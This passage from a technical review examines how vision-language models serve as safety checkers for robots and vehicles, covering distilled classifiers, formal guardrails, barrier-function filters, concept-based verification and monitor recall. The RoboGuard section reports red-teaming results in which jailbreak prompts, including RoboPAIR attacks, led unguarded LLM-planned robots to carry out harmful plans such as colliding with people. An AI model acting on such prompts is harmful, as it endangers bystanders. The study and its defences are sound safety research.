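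VISOR grades task performance, not safety, so an arm that sweeps a full cup across a laptop can still get credit for picking up the orange. To detect the hazard, a tester would need to add the liquid rule to the prompt and measure the model's errors on that rule separately. The recording would at least show the arm's whole path, whereas a judge that sees only an instruction and a starting picture has to guess it.

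### Copying a model's verdicts into a faster one

Large models are too slow to judge every frame while a car is moving. In *LSRE*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured a median delay of 2.9 seconds for GPT-5-mini, including network time. A car at 50 km/h travels about 40 metres in that time. They instead use distillation, training a small model to reproduce the answers of a large one, and run only the small model in the car.

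LSRE starts with simulated drives recorded at ten frames per second by four cameras. The large model judges every tenth frame for semantic danger, such as failing to stop for a school bus. Training treats each verdict as valid for the next nine frames too. A second network, called a world model, compresses the camera views into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change as the car moves. The small classifier learns to separate safe from unsafe states using these numbers. It scores the present state and up to 50 predicted future ones, so it can warn of danger about five seconds ahead. A final filter keeps the output from switching back and forth when the score is near the boundary.

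Cheng and colleagues tested LSRE on emergency vehicles, construction zones and school buses. Each situation had a version with many training clips and a visually different version with only ten.

| Test | GPT-5-mini accuracy | GPT-5-mini recall | LSRE accuracy | LSRE recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenes | 94.1% | 90.4% | 89.5% | 94.4% |
| Scenes with ten training clips | 84.8% | 89.7% | 81.3% | 87.4% |

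Recall here means the share of unsafe frames that the system flagged. LSRE takes about 9 milliseconds per frame, and in familiar scenes it has higher recall than the model that trained it, but it raises more false alarms. The published accuracy and recall for familiar emergency-vehicle scenes imply that LSRE flagged about 25% of the safe frames, compared with about 2% for GPT-5-mini. In half an hour of ordinary simulated driving, the false-alarm rate was 0.98%, or about 18 seconds of unnecessary warnings.

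Some of the false alarms may be early warnings. In construction zones, LSRE gave its first warning an average of 3.3 seconds before the hazard began, compared with 0.25 seconds for GPT-5-mini. However, a classifier that raises alarms too readily will also tend to raise them early. In one example, LSRE's risk score began to change when a car started a right turn, before it met a stopped school bus. The experiment doesn't show whether the bus was already visible to the cameras or the classifier had learned that right turns often led to buses in its training clips.

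Distillation changes what the rule means in practice. Let d(x) be the small classifier's verdict, alongside the large model's verdict g(x) and the intended meaning h(x). Training pushes d towards g, and h enters only to the extent that g agrees with it. An unsafe scene gets past the classifier either because the large model would also have missed it or because the classifier failed to copy a correct warning. The overall chance of a miss is therefore at most the sum of two chances:

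P(h true, d false) ≤ P(h true, g false) + P(g true, d false)

For example, if the large model misses danger in 3% of all scenes and the classifier fails to copy its warning in another 4%, the classifier could miss danger in up to 7%. A test that compares the classifier only with the large model measures the 4% but not the 3%.

LSRE's labelling scheme adds errors of its own. If a bus puts out its stop sign two frames after the large model has judged the scene safe, the next eight frames get the wrong label. Each query to the large model also includes its previous verdict, which may make a mistake last longer. The trained classifier doesn't use the text of the rule, so to add tram stops to the school-bus rule, developers have to label new scenes and retrain the classifier rather than just edit a sentence.

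### Using a judge's scores to train a driver

*VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's judgements earlier, while a driving program is still learning. Qwen-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, scores the safety of each moment from 0 to 1, using recorded front-camera images and the car's speed. The prompt describes points on the scale, such as 1.0 for an empty highway, 0.5 for a pedestrian near the kerb, 0.3 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian in the car's lane. A world model learns to predict these scores, so the driving program can practise on imagined journeys without the large model.

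The score, written α, controls how strongly the program learns from each moment:

weight = (ε + (1 − ε)α) × exp(βA)

A measures how much more reward an action is expected to earn than the program's usual behaviour in that state, β controls how strongly this difference counts, and ε keeps the weight above zero. With ε = 0.1, a scene scored 1.0 keeps its full weight, while a scene scored 0.2 keeps 28%. The program therefore learns less from high rewards earned in dangerous-looking scenes.

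The score depends only on the scene, so if a pedestrian is about to cross, a low score reduces the weights for braking and accelerating by the same factor. Qu and colleagues prove that the score never changes which of two actions in the same state has the higher weight. The pressure to choose the safer action comes from a separate cost, which they calculate from geometric quantities: collisions, time to collision, distance from other objects and lane departure. The proofs describe how the weights behave during training and do not guarantee that the finished program will obey any rule.

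Adding the model's scores to the program reduced its average cost in six kinds of simulated driving task. The cost fell from 21.6 to 18.8 in the four-lane task, for example, and from 3.8 to 1.8 in left turns. The results varied widely between runs, and the program completed only 1% to 52% of its routes, depending on the task. The cost is geometric, so the tests do not show whether the program became better at recognising a pedestrian's intention or obeying a semantic rule.

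The model's scores fell as the simulator's measure of danger rose, but they could remain high when a collision was imminent or had already happened. Qu and colleagues suggest two reasons. Pretrained models are still poor at recognising accidents in simulated scenes without specific training, and the recordings, made by expert driving programs, contained few crashes. Those few were often unusual, such as another car hitting the vehicle from behind, which the front camera could not see. Qu and colleagues therefore capped the score at 0.4 whenever the simulator reported extreme danger. On the prompt's own scale, 0.4 means a yellow light or a car ahead slowing quickly, so a crash can still get the same score as these much milder events. The cap also depends on collision data from the simulator, which ordinary recordings of city streets do not include.

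### RoboGuard: from rules to a formula

In RoboGuard, a model drafts a formal constraint rather than giving the final verdict. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard for robots whose plans come from a language model that a malicious user might manipulate. Before deployment, a developer writes general rules and describes the commands the robot can execute, such as "goto" and "inspect". In the paper's tests, the rules were to respect privacy, avoid physically harming anyone and stay away from hazardous areas.

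A separate language model, which they call the root of trust, applies these rules to the robot's current surroundings. It does not see the user's prompt, so a user cannot directly talk it out of the rules. It doesn't see the camera images either. It receives a text map, called the world model in this system, that lists nearby objects and regions and how they connect. For a map with a person, a drill and a doorway, it produced these constraints:

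- always not goto(person_1)
- always not inspect(drill_1)
- always (goto(doorway_1) → eventually not goto(doorway_1))

The last constraint is meant to stop the robot from blocking the doorway. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot that stood there for an hour and then left would satisfy the constraint.

RoboGuard combines the constraints into one formula, φ_safe, converts it into an automaton, and runs the proposed plan through the automaton one command at a time. If the plan satisfies φ_safe, the algorithm returns it unchanged. Otherwise it discards the whole plan and returns φ_safe itself as the robot's specification. Ravichandran and colleagues describe this stage as following the user's wishes as far as safety allows, but the algorithm in the paper doesn't try to keep the harmless steps of a rejected plan.

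The output is formally guaranteed to satisfy φ_safe whatever plan the language model proposes. In Jackson's terms, this establishes the specification S. To conclude that the robot will harm nobody, engineers also need the domain assumption that any behaviour satisfying φ_safe is harmless in the actual building. That assumption holds only if the map is accurate, the rules are translated correctly, and the commands do what their names suggest. For example, "always not goto(person_1)" forbids the command to approach the person but still allows the robot to go to a room it can reach only by passing through the spot where the person is standing.

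The researchers tested RoboGuard against seven kinds of harmful request, including blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person. They wrote ten versions of each and tried them in three simulated environments. Direct requests rarely worked even without RoboGuard, so prompts designed to get past the planner's safeguards are a better test of its effect.

| Type of request | Harmful plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
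|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.25% | 0.1% |
| Request inside a fixed deceptive template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the unprotected robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR with full access to RoboGuard's internal state | not tested | 5.2% |

RoboGuard allowed all the harmless tasks, but there were only ten. On a real wheeled robot, it blocked all 35 harmful requests in each of two tests, one with direct requests and one with RoboPAIR prompts. Without RoboGuard, every RoboPAIR prompt had succeeded.

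Because the enforcement step is exact, if a harmful plan satisfies φ_safe, the fault lies in the formula or the map. When the root-of-trust model could not reason step by step, successful attacks in the office building rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. Adding more randomness to its answers increased the rate to 25.7%. The model wrote worse formulas after these changes, though the automaton worked equally well in all three cases.

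One experiment on the real robot shows how the protection that the guarantee provides depends on the map. A user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard produced no constraint and allowed the robot to explore. When the robot detected a person and added them to the map, RoboGuard forbade it to approach them. If the detector had missed the person, the guarantee would still have held, but no constraint would have protected them.

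### From rules to forbidden regions

The semantic safety filter of Brunke and colleagues works on the arm's continuous motion. The filter describes each forbidden region with a function h, which is positive outside the region, zero on its boundary and negative inside. (This h measures position and is not the intended meaning h(x).) At each step, the filter chooses the joint velocities closest to the operator's command that satisfy

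dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, unrelated to the safety score in VLM-SAFE. Far from the boundary, h is large and the arm may approach quickly. As h shrinks, the permitted speed of approach falls, and at the boundary h may no longer decrease. A function with this property is called a control barrier function. When the language model asks for caution, the filter uses a smaller α, which makes the arm slow down earlier.

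The theorem guarantees that if the gripper starts outside the forbidden regions, such as the space above the laptop, it will never enter them. This assumes that the joints follow the commanded velocities and that the filter can always find velocities satisfying all its constraints. The guarantee covers only position, so it does not rule out spilling water from the cup. The instruction not to tilt the cup is a penalty that the filter weighs against following the operator's command, so the filter may still allow some tilt. In one test, the penalty reduced the median rotation speed by 75%.

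Brunke and colleagues used GPT-4o to draft the constraints for a robot arm. When they asked for the whole list at once, it found 78% of the constraints in a reference set of more than 50, and only 29% of those it proposed were in the set. When they asked about one object and relationship at a time, it found 99%, and 60% of its proposals were correct. The missing 1% is more dangerous than the incorrect 40%, which only restrict the arm unnecessarily. The researchers adjusted the prompt until it performed well enough on this set, so GPT-4o may miss more constraints in new homes.

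They then moved a real arm by remote control through 40 trajectories. With a cup of water near a laptop and books, the arm violated a constraint 59% of the time with no filter, 42% with a purely geometric filter and 0% with the semantic filter. The semantic filter also had no violations in the other scenes. But the researchers counted only violations of the constraints that GPT-4o had drafted, so breaking a constraint missing from the draft would not have counted. The 0% is therefore evidence that the enforcement works, but the 99% is the relevant figure for whether the constraints were complete.

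The scenes were also static. The filter relies on a map built beforehand from about 50 to 200 images, so if someone moves the laptop afterward, the forbidden region stays where the laptop was.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system that updates a mobile robot's constraints as the robot moves. CORE gives a vision-language model the current camera image and general guidance such as "follow pedestrian social norms". The model identifies safe and unsafe areas using four spatial terms: on, near, around and between. In a corridor with a wet-floor sign, it might mark the floor as safe and the area around the sign as unsafe.

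A segmentation model finds the pixels for each object, and ordinary code turns the spatial terms into shapes, for example by enlarging an object's outline to represent "around". The system subtracts the unsafe pixels from the safe ones and uses depth measurements to project the result onto a grid of the floor. It estimates the probability that each grid cell is safe as the fraction of the cell's observations that were safe. Cells above a chosen threshold form the safe area, and a control barrier function keeps the robot inside it.

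The estimate can be misleading when the same error recurs. If the segmentation model misses the wet-floor sign in eight of ten frames, the cells around it could receive a safety estimate of 0.8. That is above a threshold of 0.7, so the robot could enter the wet area. As with the ten frames at the crossing, the eight misses may share one cause, such as glare on the sign.

CORE aims to keep the robot within the safe area with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk. The calculation uses a conservative estimate of how likely the system is to detect an unsafe area at each position relative to the robot. It also sets aside part of δ for situations in which the vision-language model cannot recognise the danger. If δ is 5% and designers reserve 2% for such situations, 3% remains for other failures to detect danger. The guarantee is an average over many environments, so it does not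 ensure 95% safety in a particular corridor where the model always misreads the sign. It also assumes that an update never marks the robot's current position as unsafe, so the system must detect each danger before the robot reaches it.

In simulated and real-world tests, CORE prevented nearly five times as many unsafe plans as methods that could not reason about context, and it behaved similarly to a version given the correct context.

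### The cup and the laptop

Suppose a user tells a robot arm to move an open cup of water to a shelf, and the shortest path crosses a laptop. Each design would need different information to prevent a spill, and some would need changes before they could handle the rule.

| Design | What it would check | How water could still reach the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution in the prompt | Whether the instruction breaks the written rule | The model approves "move the cup to the shelf" without predicting the path |
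| Distilled classifier, as in LSRE | Whether each frame resembles scenes the large model called unsafe | The training scenes contained tablets but no laptops |
| RoboGuard | Whether the planned commands satisfy a formula | The robot has no command that distinguishes a path over the laptop from a path around it |
| Semantic safety filter | Whether the next motion would enter a forbidden region | The map gives the laptop the wrong label, or the cup tilts nearby |
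| CORE | Whether the robot would leave a safe area of floor | A floor grid cannot represent the space above a desk |

A constitution check needs the fewest changes, because the rule can go into the prompt as written. But to catch the danger in this example, it would have to examine the planned path or run again during the movement. RoboGuard would need commands that specify a route. CORE would need a three-dimensional map, a term for "above", and a way to make the constraint depend on what the robot is holding.

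The semantic safety filter already has these features, and it gives the strongest protection once the laptop is on its map with the right label. But it identifies the carried object only by name, so if the name is "mug", the language model has to guess whether the mug contains anything.

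## What does a proof establish when its predicates are computed by a neural network?

The semantic safety filter comes with a theorem that the gripper stays out of whatever regions the model has marked. A theorem can also include a learned model's verdicts in the property to be proved. For example, an engineer might try to prove that a vision network's output fits concepts such as "wheels" or "ears" for every image in some set, using a second network to determine what counts as wheels.

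*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposed a general approach in which developers train specialised "specification networks" to stand in for semantic properties and use them as terms in logical formulas. Mangal and colleagues use CLIP instead, so a new concept needs only a few captions. They verify an image classifier rather than a robot, but their study sets out every step from the wording of a rule to the proof.

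### A language for concepts

Their specification language, Con_spec, has two basic predicates:

- con₁ > con₂, the "strength predicate", means that concept con₁ is more strongly present in image x than con₂.
- predict(x, c) means that the classifier assigns image x to class c.

"And", "or" and "not" join these into formulas. One example is

predict(x, truck) → wheels > ears

which requires that whenever the classifier answers "truck", wheels are more strongly present than ears. The aim is to check that the classifier gives its answer for the right reasons. A formula can also run the other way, for example by requiring that an image with wheels and metal but no ears be classified as a truck or a car.

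These concepts have no meaning until someone supplies a concept map, rep, which assigns each concept a numerical strength in each image. "Wheels > ears" is true of an image when rep gives wheels the higher number. Con_spec accepts any function as rep, including another neural network.

A complete claim therefore names a classifier f, a concept map rep, a set of images B and a formula e. Mangal and colleagues write it as

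(f, rep, B) ⊨ e

which means that e is true for every image in B when rep interprets the concepts. The same classifier can satisfy a formula under one concept map and violate it under another, even if the images are identical.

### From captions to concept scores

To build rep, the researchers insert each concept into dozens of caption templates, producing captions such as "a photo containing a metallic object". They average the captions' CLIP vectors to get a direction for the concept, then measure the concept's strength in an image as the cosine similarity between that direction and the image's vector.

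If the image's vector came from CLIP, a proof about the classifier would also have to cover CLIP's large image encoder. The researchers avoid this by borrowing the classifier's own internal vectors. Like many image classifiers, theirs has an encoder, which turns the image into an embedding, and a head, which turns the embedding into a class. Earlier work had found that an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix M and adds a constant vector d, can carry one network's embeddings approximately into CLIP's space. The researchers choose M and d so that, across the training images, each mapped embedding lands as close as possible to CLIP's own embedding of the same image. The concept map is then

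rep(con)(x) = cos(M·enc(x) + d, direction of con)

where enc(x) is the classifier's embedding of x. CLIP's image encoder helps to fit the map, but has no role afterwards. When the solver asks whether a picture contains wheels, the answer comes from the embedding of the classifier under test.

### Why the last layer is enough

With this concept map, both predicates depend on the image only through enc(x), so two images with the same embedding get the same class and concept scores. By Theorem 1, the classifier therefore satisfies a formula on all images in B exactly when its head satisfies the formula on all their embeddings. The proof establishes this for the two basic predicates and then extends it to "not", "and" and "or". Checking the head on those embeddings does not involve the encoder, which contains nearly all of the network.

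The classifier in the study is ResNet18, a widely used image-recognition network whose embeddings are lists of 512 numbers and whose head is a single linear layer. To test the truck formula, a solver searches for an embedding that meets three conditions:

- It lies in the chosen region.
- Its score for "truck" is at least as high as its score for each of the other nine classes.
- After the affine map, it is closer to the direction for ears than to the direction for wheels.

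Cosine similarity divides by the length of the mapped vector, which would make the last condition nonlinear, but the same length appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. All three conditions are therefore linear, and the solver took at most a few seconds per formula. An embedding that meets all three is a counterexample, and if none exists, the formula is proved for the region.

An invented example with two numbers instead of 512 shows how the result depends on the region. Suppose the head outputs "truck" when w₁ is greater than w₂, and the score for wheels minus the score for ears is w₁ − 0.8w₂ − 0.1. If w₁ lies between 0.6 and 1 and w₂ between 0 and 0.5, the difference is smallest at the corner (0.6, 0.5), where it is 0.1. It is therefore positive throughout the region, which proves the formula. If both numbers can range from 0 to 1, the point (0.1, 0.05) is a counterexample,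 because the head outputs "truck" there but the difference is −0.04.

### The RIVAL10 study

Mangal and colleagues tested the method on RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, including trucks, planes, ships and frogs. Annotators had labeled 18 attributes in each photograph, such as wheels, wings and wet, and Mangal and colleagues used these as the concepts. A concept counted as relevant to a class if annotators had marked it in more than 70% of that class's training images. Trucks have six relevant concepts and twelve irrelevant ones, and pairing each relevant concept with each irrelevant one gives 72 comparisons, such as "wheels > wings". The ten classes together give 522 comparisons.

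ResNet18 classified 96.73% of the test images correctly, and CLIP classified 98.79%. On the test images, the affine map accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings (R² = 0.786).

Before attempting any proofs, the researchers measured how often each comparison held on test images of the class it was meant for. For trucks, the rates were consistently high with scores from either CLIP's embeddings or ResNet18's mapped ones, except for comparisons involving the concept "text". For the proofs, they kept only comparisons that held on more than 95% of the training images. When they verified CLIP itself, this left 37 of the 72 truck comparisons.

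This check is the main evidence that rep's scores mean what their names suggest, but it compares the scores with each image's class, not its contents. A concept map that recognised trucks as a whole and returned a fixed list of scores, with wheels high and ears low, would pass perfectly, even on a truck whose wheels are hidden behind a wall. The attribute labels in RIVAL10 would allow a stricter test on individual images, though the method is meant to work without such labels.

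The strength predicate also makes it harder to say what the right answer is. People can agree that a photograph of an empty truck shows wheels and no ears. But if a dog is leaning out of the truck's window, the picture shows both wheels and ears, and nobody has defined what it means for one to be "more strongly present", so in Jackson's terms the predicate has no designation.

### What the solver proved

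The researchers chose the regions in three ways. Each region is a box that sets a lower and an upper limit for each of the 512 numbers in an embedding. The limits come from the smallest and largest values among a chosen group of images. The published results cover trucks and cars.

| Images that set the limits | Number of boxes per class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All images that ResNet18 assigns to the class | 1 | Larger violations than in the box of correctly classified images |
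| Only the images it assigns to the class correctly | 1 | Smaller violations for every formula |
| Groups of images that produce similar patterns of neuron activity | 11 for trucks, 10 for cars | Smallest violations overall, with different formulas failing in different boxes |

Three of the small boxes, two for trucks and one for cars, had zero violation on every formula. Each contained a single valid input, because its lower and upper limits were equal in every dimension. A proof over such a box shows no more than running the network once on that image and reading off its class and concept scores. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, and compare their results to local robustness proofs, which show that a network's answer stays the same near a particular input.

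Some of these failures were unavoidable because a comparison could enter the study if it held on 96% of a class's training images. If an image on which the comparison fails is correctly classified and helps set a box's limits, that image is a counterexample, and no solver can prove the formula for the box.

For formulas that failed, the researchers reported the largest violation, meaning the most by which the wrong concept could outscore the right one. They take a small value as a sign that the formula is likely to hold. But the number describes only the worst point in the box, so it would be the same whether one embedding in a million broke the formula or half of them did. It also isn't a difference between cosine similarities, because the encoding drops the length of the mapped vector. In the tests on CLIP, the violation reached about 6, whereas two cosines can differ by at most 2.

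### Which images should the proof cover?

Ideally, B would contain every image the system might realistically receive and nothing else. A proof over all possible combinations of pixels would be stronger, but most of those combinations are noise, and the researchers found that attempts at such proofs usually failed without producing a useful counterexample. They describe defining the ideal B as an unsolved problem, since nobody knows how to specify the realistic images mathematically without omitting some or including unrealistic ones.

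A box includes embeddings that no photograph produces. If two of the 512 numbers always rise together in photographs of trucks, a box built from the smallest and largest value of each number still includes points where one is high and the other is low. A solver for linear problems finds its worst cases at the edges of the region, so it tends to return such points. Mangal and colleagues report that violations often came from this kind of noise in B. A counterexample may therefore reveal a fault in the classifier, a badly chosen formula or a misread concept, or it may correspond to no image at all. Engineers can't tell which by looking at it, because the solver returns an embedding and not a picture.

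A box can also leave out real images. A new photograph of a truck falls outside if any of its 512 numbers exceeds a limit, and the proof then doesn't cover it. *NLP Verification* (2024) reports the same problem for language models, using boxes around sentence embeddings. The most verifiable boxes in that study contained only 47.67% and 28.74% of unseen sentences.

The experiments on CLIP itself show both problems. The researchers centred each box on the average embedding of a class and extended it by 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations in each dimension. An image generator produced recognisable, if imperfect, cars from the average car embedding, which suggests the centre of that box was sensible. The solver still found a counterexample for every formula in every box, and the largest violation grew from about 0.3 in the smallest boxes to about 6 in the largest.

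Even the largest of those boxes may contain few real images. A range of two standard deviations either side of the mean covers about 95% of a normal distribution in one dimension. If all 512 dimensions were normal and independent, an embedding would fall inside every range about once in 20 billion cases. Real dimensions are correlated, so the true share is probably much higher, but a box that is wide in each dimension can still exclude nearly all embeddings.

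Mangal and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by checking formulas while the system runs. B is then the single image that has just arrived, and evaluating the formula requires no proof. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, tried this with the same classifier, the same concepts and CLIP. For each new image, their monitor evaluates all 324 ordered pairs of concepts and compares the resulting pattern with those typical of correct and incorrect answers.

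For individual classes, the monitor detected between 50% and 100% of the misclassified images, but the overall figure in the same table is only 16.3%. It passed 95.1% of the images that ResNet18 had classified correctly. Hu and colleagues attribute the low overall detection rate to a shortage of examples. ResNet18 misclassified only 163 test images, and three-quarters of those were used to build the patterns, which left about 40 for testing across ten classes. The high rates for single classes are therefore each based on only a few images.

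### The plane that reads as a ship

CLIP correctly labels one test photograph as a plane when it processes the picture directly, but ResNet18 labels it a ship. When the researchers use the affine map to carry ResNet18's embedding into CLIP's space, CLIP's classification head also labels it a ship. The same happens with a photograph of a ship that ResNet18 labels a frog.

Now consider the formula

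predict(x, ship) → wet > wings

which says that an image classified as a ship should look more wet than winged. A person looking at the plane would see wings, so the formula ought to fail and expose the mistake. But rep never looks at the photograph. It reads ResNet18's embedding, which already resembles that of a ship. If the embedding also scores higher for "wet" than for "wings", as one would expect of a ship, the formula comes out true. Mangal and colleagues don't give the concept scores for this picture, so whether it does in this case is unknown.

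Of the 163 images that ResNet18 misclassified, Hu and colleagues found that CLIP labelled 145 correctly. For 61 of those 145, CLIP's head gave a wrong label when applied to the mapped embedding, the same kind of mismatch as with the plane. For the other 84, it still gave the right label, which suggests that the fault lay in ResNet18's head.

The mismatch may come from ResNet18's encoder or from the affine map. To test whether it indicates a fault in the encoder, Hu and colleagues damaged the network by randomising some of its weights. The mismatch appeared in 4,271 of 4,676 errors when they damaged neurons throughout the encoder, but in only 101 of 4,672 when they damaged the head. When they damaged a single block inside the encoder, it appeared in only 1,183 of 4,247 errors, so an error without the mismatch can still come from the encoder.

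ResNet18 was also tested on images altered to cause mistakes, with pixel changes too small for people to notice. Under the more effective attack, it classified none of them correctly. For the images it wrongly called trucks, most of the comparisons relevant to trucks came out true, even though the pictures showed other things. A formula like "predict(truck) → wheels > ears" would often pass on such images, because the predicted class and the comparison are both computed from the same faulty embedding.

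The affine map can add its own errors. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) mapped embeddings into CLIP's space and back, then measured concepts with separately trained detectors. For ResNet18, the strength of "horns" fell from 0.77 to 0.65 after the mapping. For VGG19, it fell from 0.99 to 0.44, while the strength of "wings" rose from almost 0 to 0.33. They suspect that the map loses information when it reduces VGG19's 4,096-dimensional embeddings to CLIP's 512 dimensions.

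### Does the classifier use the concept?

Reading concepts from the classifier's embedding is reasonable if the goal is to explain the classifier, and Mangal and colleagues present their formulas mainly as formal explanations. "Wheels > ears" then means that the classifier represents wheels more strongly than ears. But the truck formula means only that this occurs together with a prediction of "truck". It could be true of a classifier that recognises trucks by the road beneath them, as long as its embeddings of trucks also contain traces of wheels.

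Canizales and colleagues look for a causal connection between concepts and a classifier's answer by erasing concepts. They adjust an embedding until its similarity to a concept is zero, map it back to the classifier and see whether the answer changes. A set of concepts counts as sufficient if the answer stays the same whenever those concepts remain, whichever others are erased. One sufficient set for ships was boat, sausage, wreck and sea, which suggests that the classifier uses some irrelevant features.

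With up to 300 concepts, testing every combination is infeasible, so the algorithm erases all the other concepts at once and assumes that restoring any of them would not change the answer. Canizales and colleagues tested this assumption by restoring random concepts one at a time. The answer stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of checks, depending on the network and the class. They acknowledge that they cannot guarantee sufficiency in the strict sense, so the explanations have a formal definition but only statistical support. Their results for the smallest sets whose removal changes the answer do not depend on this assumption.

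### Soundness relative to an interpretation

A verification method is sound if everything it proves is true. Mangal and colleagues state that theirs is sound "only with respect to the interpretation" that rep gives to the predicates. For the truck formula, g(x) is rep's verdict on "wheels > ears" and h(x) is the intended meaning, supposing that people can agree on it. The claims are then:

- Proved: for every x in B, if the classifier answers "truck", then g(x) is true.
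- Wanted: for every x in B, if the classifier answers "truck", then h(x) is true.
- Missing: for every x in B that the classifier calls a truck, if g(x) is true, then h(x) is true.

The solver receives the weights of the head, the affine map, the concept directions and the limits of the box. None of these contains h, so the proof cannot test whether g matches h. If a programmer swapped the captions for wheels and ears, the solver would still run, and any proof it found would be valid for the wrong property. By contrast, the solver's analysis would include any error in the head's weights.

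The predicate's position in the formula determines which half of the grounding assumption is missing. In the truck formula, the predicate comes after the arrow, so the danger is that g is true when h is false. In "pedestrian about to cross → car brakes", the predicate comes before the arrow, so the danger is that g is false when h is true. A threshold that makes one rule safer can therefore make another less reliable, as with negated terms.

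Mangal and colleagues defend the approach by saying that they attempt proofs only for concepts that the vision-language model represents well, and that they expect rep to improve as developers train larger models on more data. Both would bring g closer to h, but neither changes what the theorem establishes. A new model also gives the concepts new directions, so engineers would have to repeat every proof. A formula that was true under the old concept map might be false under the new one.

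*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) certifies that a model's prediction stays the same as an image's representation changes in a way described by a text prompt. The calculation allows for a limited mismatch between images and text, called a misalignment budget. This makes the assumption explicit, but the certificate still depends on the real mismatch staying within the budget. The paper warns against treating its results as guarantees for arbitrary real-world changes or safety-critical use.

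Another response is to leave perception out of the guarantee. In *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026), a vision-language model writes a radiology report, software converts the findings into logical terms, and a solver checks whether the diagnosis follows from them under rules that clinicians have reviewed. The solver can catch a report that lists the signs of fluid around the lung but draws an inconsistent conclusion. But if the model misses those signs in the X-ray and reports a healthy lung, the report passes because its findings and diagnosis agree.

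## How often do the models misjudge safety?

Engineers have to measure how well the model predicate g(x) matches the intended meaning h(x), because they cannot prove that the two agree. They collect scenes, independently label each one safe or unsafe, and count the model's misses and false alarms. Unsafe recall is the share of truly unsafe scenes that the model flags. The main figure in many studies is instead accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct.

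### Why accuracy misleads when danger is rare

Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, labelled 34,912 frames from 25 recordings of mobile robots. Only 1,419 of the frames, about 4%, were unsafe. Suppose that two imaginary monitors have to separate those frames from the other 33,493. Monitor A never raises an alarm. Monitor B flags 90% of the unsafe frames but also 10% of the others. A confusion table counts each combination of true label and verdict:

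| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe frames flagged | 0 | 1,277 |
| Unsafe frames missed | 1,419 | 142 |
| Other frames wrongly flagged | 0 | 3,349 |
| Other frames correctly passed | 33,493 | 30,144 |
| Accuracy | 95.9% | 90.0% |
| Unsafe recall | 0% | 90% |

Monitor A is useless, yet it is almost six percentage points more accurate than monitor B.

Only 28% of Monitor B's alarms are real, and that share falls as danger becomes rarer. If one frame in 10,000 were unsafe, which is closer to what a robot would normally encounter, the monitor would raise about 1,100 false alarms for every true one. Operators tend to switch off a monitor that raises that many false alarms.

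A useless monitor can also be well calibrated. If monitor A attached a confidence of 96% to every frame it passed, it would be right 95.9% of the time, so it would be almost perfectly calibrated and still miss every unsafe frame.

### Three open models on 25 robot recordings

Farooq and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision. They gave each model 2 to 32 consecutive camera frames and asked whether the robot's current situation was safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. In half of the tests, the prompt also included the robot's speed, the distance to obstacles measured by a laser scanner, and an estimate of how the robot would stop. They tested 96 configurations, combining the three models, the two kinds of input and 16 different numbers of frames. They did not train the models on any of these recordings.

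The best configuration flagged only about 15 of the 1,419 unsafe frames, a recall of 1.06%. This failure is hard to see in overall accuracy, because a monitor that always answered "safe" would have scored 71.6%. Qwen with camera frames alone scored between 71.7% and 73.4%, while InternVL and LLaVA scored below 67% in every configuration.

The published recall figures for Qwen with 32 camera frames imply the following counts:

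| True label | Frames | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 24,996 | 22,924 (91.7%) | 2,072 |
| Potentially unsafe | 8,497 | 2,629 (30.9%) | 5,868 |
| Unsafe | 1,419 | 0 (0%) | 1,419 |

Adding the sensor data to the prompt raised the share of potentially unsafe frames that Qwen recognised from 30.9% to 50.4%. Its accuracy nevertheless fell slightly, from 73.2% to 72.8%, which implies that the share of safe frames it mislabelled rose from about 8% to 15%. This change could be worthwhile for a safety monitor, but anyone choosing a configuration by accuracy would reject it. Farooq and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the three labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The highest macro-F1 was 44.9%, compared with about 28% for always answering "safe".

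Longer histories did not help much. Qwen's accuracy hardly changed between 2 and 32 frames. InternVL's fell from 66.1% with 2 frames to 48.9% with 18, so the additional frames seem to have reduced its accuracy.

### What "unsafe" meant in those recordings

The researchers derived the labels from distance and contact sensors, with different thresholds for each set of recordings:

| Recordings | Labelled unsafe | Labelled potentially unsafe | Unsafe frames |
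|---|---|---|---|
| HuRoN, 15 indoor recordings | Bumper contact, or a pedestrian closer than 0.6 m | Proximity signal, or a pedestrian at 0.6–1.2 m | 211 of 16,862 |
| PAL Robotics, 3 indoor recordings | An obstacle in front closer than 0.35 m | An obstacle at 0.35–0.8 m | 962 of 9,249 |
| CrowdBot, 7 recordings in outdoor crowds | A pedestrian or obstacle closer than 0.5 m | One at 0.5–1.2 m | 246 of 8,801 |

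These conditions are geometric, so the study measures how well a model's judgements of danger match a distance threshold, not how well it recognises semantic hazards such as a cup of water above a laptop.

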